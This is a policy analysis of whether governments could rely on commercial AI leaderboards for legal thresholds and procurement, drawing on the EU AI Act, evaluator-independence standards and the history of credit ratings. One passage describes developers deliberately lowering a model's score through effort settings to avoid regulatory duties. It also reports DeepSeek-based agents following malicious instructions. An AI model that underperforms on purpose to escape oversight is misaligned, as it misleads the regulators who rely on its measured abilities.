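Suppose a law put extra duties on every model that scored at least $T$ on an index. If a model's true score is $\theta$ and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance that the law catches it is

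$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta-T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. Artificial Analysis aims for a margin of one point either way on its Intelligence Index. If that is a 95% margin, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, and a model with a true score of 49.5 would reach a threshold of 50 about one time in six.

Changing the tests could matter far more. When Artificial Analysis revised the index in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all fell from above 50 to below it. The imaginary law's duties would then have stopped applying to all three, even though the models had not changed.

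### What the law uses now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to using benchmarks as a legal trigger. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can also add a model after weighing seven criteria, including its benchmark results, size and number of users.

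A benchmark score can therefore help bring a model under these duties, but officials decide. The Act names no particular benchmark, score or aggregator. The amount of computing is a crude guide to danger, but a developer knows it before release and can't change it by choosing easier test questions.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that developers of these models must evaluate them under standardised protocols. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a proposal in draft rules to let the Commission examine a model's weights and the systems it runs on, because tests through a developer's ordinary interface can miss some risks. Commercial aggregators can usually test closed models only through that interface.

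A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluator.

The first exception requires, among other conditions, that the new model score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk. This gives the developer a reason to want a low score. The code does not refer developers to a commercial leaderboard for these results.

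Who counts as a qualified outsider is also unsettled. The Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

Article 15 of the Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare their accuracy figures. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) overstates the article when it says that the Act requires benchmarking of all three.

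US law relies on third-party tests even less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require a score. California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) discusses how to strengthen the federal Executive Order 14409 and calls for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

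The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explored ways to support a market for outside assessors, but Keir Starmer's government, which issued it, left office in 2026.

There is no clear case of a US, UK or EU rule or tender that cites a commercial AI ranking. Thousands of public bodies publish tenders, so a few could easily have cited one without attracting notice.

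The EU's 2014 procurement directive would be an obstacle for an EU agency that wanted to use an aggregator's ranking. Under the directive, a public buyer can ask for a label only if its criteria are objective and relevant to the purchase. An outside body must set the criteria through an open process, and no company applying for the label may have decisive influence over that body. The buyer must also accept equivalent labels.

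A safety grade such as those from AILuminate might qualify, because it shows that a system met a standard. A place in Arena's top three probably wouldn't, since it depends on which other models exist. The choice of grade could also decide who wins the contract. Mistral failed the AI Safety Index, but its large model earned a Good rating from AILuminate when run with a filter.

### How governments test models

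The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test advanced models and develop testing methods. Both belong to government departments, CAISI as part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They have relied largely on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and neither publishes a general ranking like the Intelligence Index.

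CAISI has published comparisons that resemble an aggregator's. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

A government tester doesn't need developers' fees, but it can have other interests. CAISI's job includes representing US interests abroad, and the Commerce Secretary presented its DeepSeek results as proof of American superiority. The findings may well be right, but a foreign buyer would want someone else to repeat the tests.

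UK AISI has focused more on serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on how well safeguards work. It regards the science as "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. If a government institute with special access to models won't certify that they are safe, there is little case for letting a commercial leaderboard do so.

NIST also runs a more open comparison. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on shared data that nobody has used for training and publishes the results, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). This could become a public alternative to private leaderboards, although it started in July with only three tasks. In August, ANSI (2026) reported that NIST had also asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment on a draft evaluation framework.

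Governments have given private evaluators a role before. Scale AI, describing its agreement with CAISI's predecessor, calls itself the government's first independent model evaluator. Developers could pay for Scale's tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government. That choice is a serious weakness because a developer can withhold a bad result. In June 2025 Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49% of Scale.

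The US and UK institutes also belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers shared guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI (2026) presents the guidance as a way to help governments and businesses assess AI.

But members of a network don't all have equal control. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. This may have been a choice. The study relied on public documents, which don't show how the members divided the work.

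### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, published AEF-1, a standard for their own work. Transluce, a nonprofit, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum.

AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators need at least to be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

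The standard also covers contingent pay, such as a bonus if a model passes, and recusal, where someone with a personal interest in the result steps aside. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets stricter terms for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside AI companies. It rules out evaluators that a leading developer owns or governs, that do other significant business with such a developer, or that accept pay contingent on their findings.

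Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks AEF-1 leaves large gaps. He points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

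One of Bak-Coleman's examples is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. One person on the team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. A less careful evaluator could have left out the job discussions.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor of the tested company from controlling the assessor. OpenAI announced Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the Forum's twelve members for sharing funders and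 staff with the AI industry.

These criticisms of the wording are fair, and they suggest that a government shouldn't treat a completed checklist as proof of independence. They don't show that any particular evaluation was biased.

### Audits of companies

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed that outside auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its decisions about safety and the models it uses internally (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Auditors would see confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on.

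The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for advanced AI in general. Level 2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and it is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

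They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. An official "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, could take away an auditor's accreditation. Governments could require audits when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence.

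The hardest question is who would pay. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pool money in a common fund, which an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. A fund would make each evaluator less dependent on a single developer, but developers as a group could still cut the funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise treats separating the payer from the evaluator as central to financial independence.

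### Which aggregators would qualify?

The Forum's September conditions are a useful test of whether a government could treat an aggregator as independent. Applying them to public rankings is a little unfair, though, because the Forum wrote them for evaluators inside companies.

| Condition | Artificial Analysis | Arena | Epoch AI | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No developer owns or governs it | Probably met, though some backers work with developers | Probably met | Met | Probably met |
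| No other significant business with developers | Doubtful: sells private benchmarks to AI companies | Not met: OpenAI, Google and xAI are customers | Doubtful: OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath | Unclear |
| No pay contingent on findings | No known breach | No known breach | No known breach | No known breach |

None of the four clearly meets every condition. Arena is the furthest from meeting them all because it earns a large income from companies it ranks. Epoch AI probably comes closest for the tests it pays for and runs itself, since it publishes their code and most of the answers.

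AEF-1 is easier to satisfy because it applies to one evaluation at a time. Epoch AI's own run of a public science test could probably pass, but its original FrontierMath arrangement would have had difficulty because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor.

No aggregator's ranking would count as an audit under AVERI's proposal, which requires confidential access to the company. But Brundage and colleagues also want automated checks between audits, because a model can change within days. Aggregators could run some of those checks. Artificial Analysis already tests models through anonymous accounts, and those tests could reveal that a developer had changed a model after its audit.

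### Rules for other kinds of rater

Governments have long regulated private companies whose ratings move money. They mostly control how these companies behave and leave the ratings themselves alone.

In the US, a registered credit rating agency generally can't rate a client that paid for the rating and provided at least 10% of the agency's revenue in the previous year. The same limit for Arena would be $10 million per developer, based on its annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026. If five developers supplied more than half of Arena's revenue, at least one would exceed that limit.

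EU rules also bar an agency from rating a company if the same investor holds at least 10% of both. A similar rule wouldn't apply to the hypothetical fund described earlier, which owned 10% of Arena but only 1% of a developer. Yet the fund's stake in the developer was worth about 16 times its stake in Arena. A rule for AI rankings would need to consider the value of each stake as well as the percentage.

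Libor was a financial benchmark, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs and used to set payments on loans and other contracts around the world. Some banks skewed their estimates to help their traders. The EU's 2016 benchmark law required benchmark administrators to manage such conflicts of interest, publish their methods and consult users before major changes. Since January 2026, the law has applied mainly to the most widely used benchmarks.

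A duty to consult would have slowed Artificial Analysis in September 2026, when it revised its index twice within days. Slower revisions would help people with contracts tied to the score. They would also keep saturated tests in the index for longer, which is a problem when models improve every month.

ESG ratings are probably the closest match to AI rankings. Since July 2026, EU rules have required ESG rating providers to get authorisation, explain their methods and keep ratings separate from consulting. A provider that combines environmental, social and governance factors in one rating has to show how much each counts. But regulators can't tell providers what ratings to give.

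Similar rules for AI rankings could cover a publisher's customers and investors, and the weights and revisions in its rankings, without requiring a government to decide which model is best. The rules would make it easier to see why two rankings disagree, though they wouldn't guarantee that the rankings are accurate.

### Why the US took credit ratings out of its rules

For decades, US rules gave credit ratings legal force. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Other regulators followed, and some investors could buy only bonds with a high enough rating.

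Agencies then had customers even if nobody trusted their opinions, because a rating carried legal privileges. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy called this a "regulatory licence". This arrangement also made a single mistake more dangerous, since many institutions relied on the same few agencies.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to many bonds backed by risky mortgages. When those bonds failed, banks and funds that had followed the rules suffered heavy losses. Economists have also found signs that agencies favoured issuers that brought them more business.

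Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their rules with another standard. Lawmakers wanted investors and regulators to judge risk for themselves instead of leaving it to a private company.

Under the standard that replaced credit ratings in the rules for national banks, a bank may buy a bond as "investment grade" if it judges that the risk of default is low and expects full repayment on time. It can still consult ratings, but it has to do its own analysis. This standard is vaguer than a letter grade and takes more work to apply, especially for a small bank. The EU has also tried to reduce mechanical reliance on ratings, but its banks can still use them to calculate how much capital they need.

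The history of credit ratings is a strong argument against letting an AI ranking trigger a legal duty, but a weaker one against using rankings as evidence, since US banks can still consult ratings. Leaving such triggers out of new AI rules would also be easier than removing references to rankings from hundreds of rules later.

### The case for an official role

Aggregators often publish results within days of a model's release, while a government may need months to write a tender or open an investigation. They also cover far more models. Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 in November 2026, while the UK institute had tested just over 30 by the end of 2025, though in much more depth. Aggregators also put rival models through the same tests, which developers often don't do in their own reports.

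Using these results could save public money. Scale AI argues that governments would otherwise need costly testing systems of their own. The company sells an alternative to such systems, but its argument is reasonable for a town council that wants a chatbot and has nobody who can test one.

An imperfect ranking can still be useful evidence for a regulator. If an aggregator found that a model had suddenly become much better at writing cyberattacks, officials could order a closer test. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can already alert the Commission to a risky model, and the panel could draw on public results to do so. A false alarm would waste some time, but no company would face a new duty because of one score.

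To be useful in regulation or procurement, an aggregator has to publish enough for officials to judge its results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible, so that others can see an evaluation's limits and repeat it where feasible. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly says that the access evaluators have inside companies helps only if the results are useful.

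### The case against

Developers normally want high scores, but if scoring above a legal threshold brought inspections or paperwork, some would have a reason to game the test for a lower score. A lower score is easy to get, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest. A law would therefore need to specify the effort setting, the tools and how hard the tester must try to bring out a model's abilities.

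A threshold would also give a private company power over who has to obey the law. Fixing the version of the test would take that power away, but models would soon saturate the old version, and its questions would leak. A public body could approve each update instead, but then the government would lose much of the speed that made the aggregator attractive.

Branford and Kraft think private power over standards is already a problem. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary, well-meant actions can add up to an unjust system. Researchers chase the scores that bring money and recognition. Rich companies can afford to win, and they also help decide which tests matter. Smaller laboratories then have to compete on terms they didn't set, and people whose languages or needs are missing from the tests get worse products.

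They call the injustice avoidable because powerful companies could change the system and don't. Giving aggregators an official role could make the injustice worse, because a laboratory can ignore a popular leaderboard if it accepts some damage to its reputation, but it has to comply with a legal standard.

Some of their evidence is strong. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either did not define what they measured or used a contested definition. They also note that a widely used test of toxic language depends on Perspective API, a private scoring service that is about to close. A regulator that had written that test into a rule would now need a replacement.

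Branford and Kraft's argument about smaller laboratories is weaker. They show how benchmarks could shut these laboratories out, but they don't measure how often this happens or compare it with the effect of expensive chips and data. Cheap public tests can also help an unknown developer. Qwen 3.8 27B attracted attention because it nearly matched a model almost thirty times its size on a public index. Without shared tests, buyers would probably rely more on well-known developers.

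Branford and Kraft answer a similar objection, that anyone can create or enter a benchmark, by saying that large companies are still better able to turn a good result into a widely used product. This is true, but it applies to the whole AI market, and abolishing leaderboards wouldn't remove this advantage.

They also doubt that voting sites such as Arena are a democratic solution. They cite critics who say companies use visitors' votes as free labour, and that a vote between two answers leaves no room for debate about what a good answer is. A government that relied on Arena would be measuring the preferences of people who chose to visit a website, rather than those of the citizens it serves.

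Official use could also draw attention further away from problems that are hard to measure. A tender that gives points for benchmark scores encourages bidders to improve those scores, but gives them little reason to prevent rare breaches of instructions, which no current ranking counts well. Bidders also have little reason to improve performance in languages that the tests cover badly. Adan and colleagues report that automated judges were least reliable for Kiswahili in the joint test of AI agents.

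These problems remain with public testing, because the officials who write the tests decide what to leave out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

Branford and Kraft want regulators to require repeated, local tests for each use, which the people affected could challenge. They don't say who would pay or how long it would take, and results from many local tests would be hard to compare. Their proposal suits purchasing better than regulation, because an agency buys a system for particular people and tasks. A hospital could use public rankings to pick five candidates, then have its own staff and patients try them on realistic requests in the languages they speak. The rankings would save the hospital from testing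 hundreds of models, but a two-point gap at the top wouldn't decide the contract.
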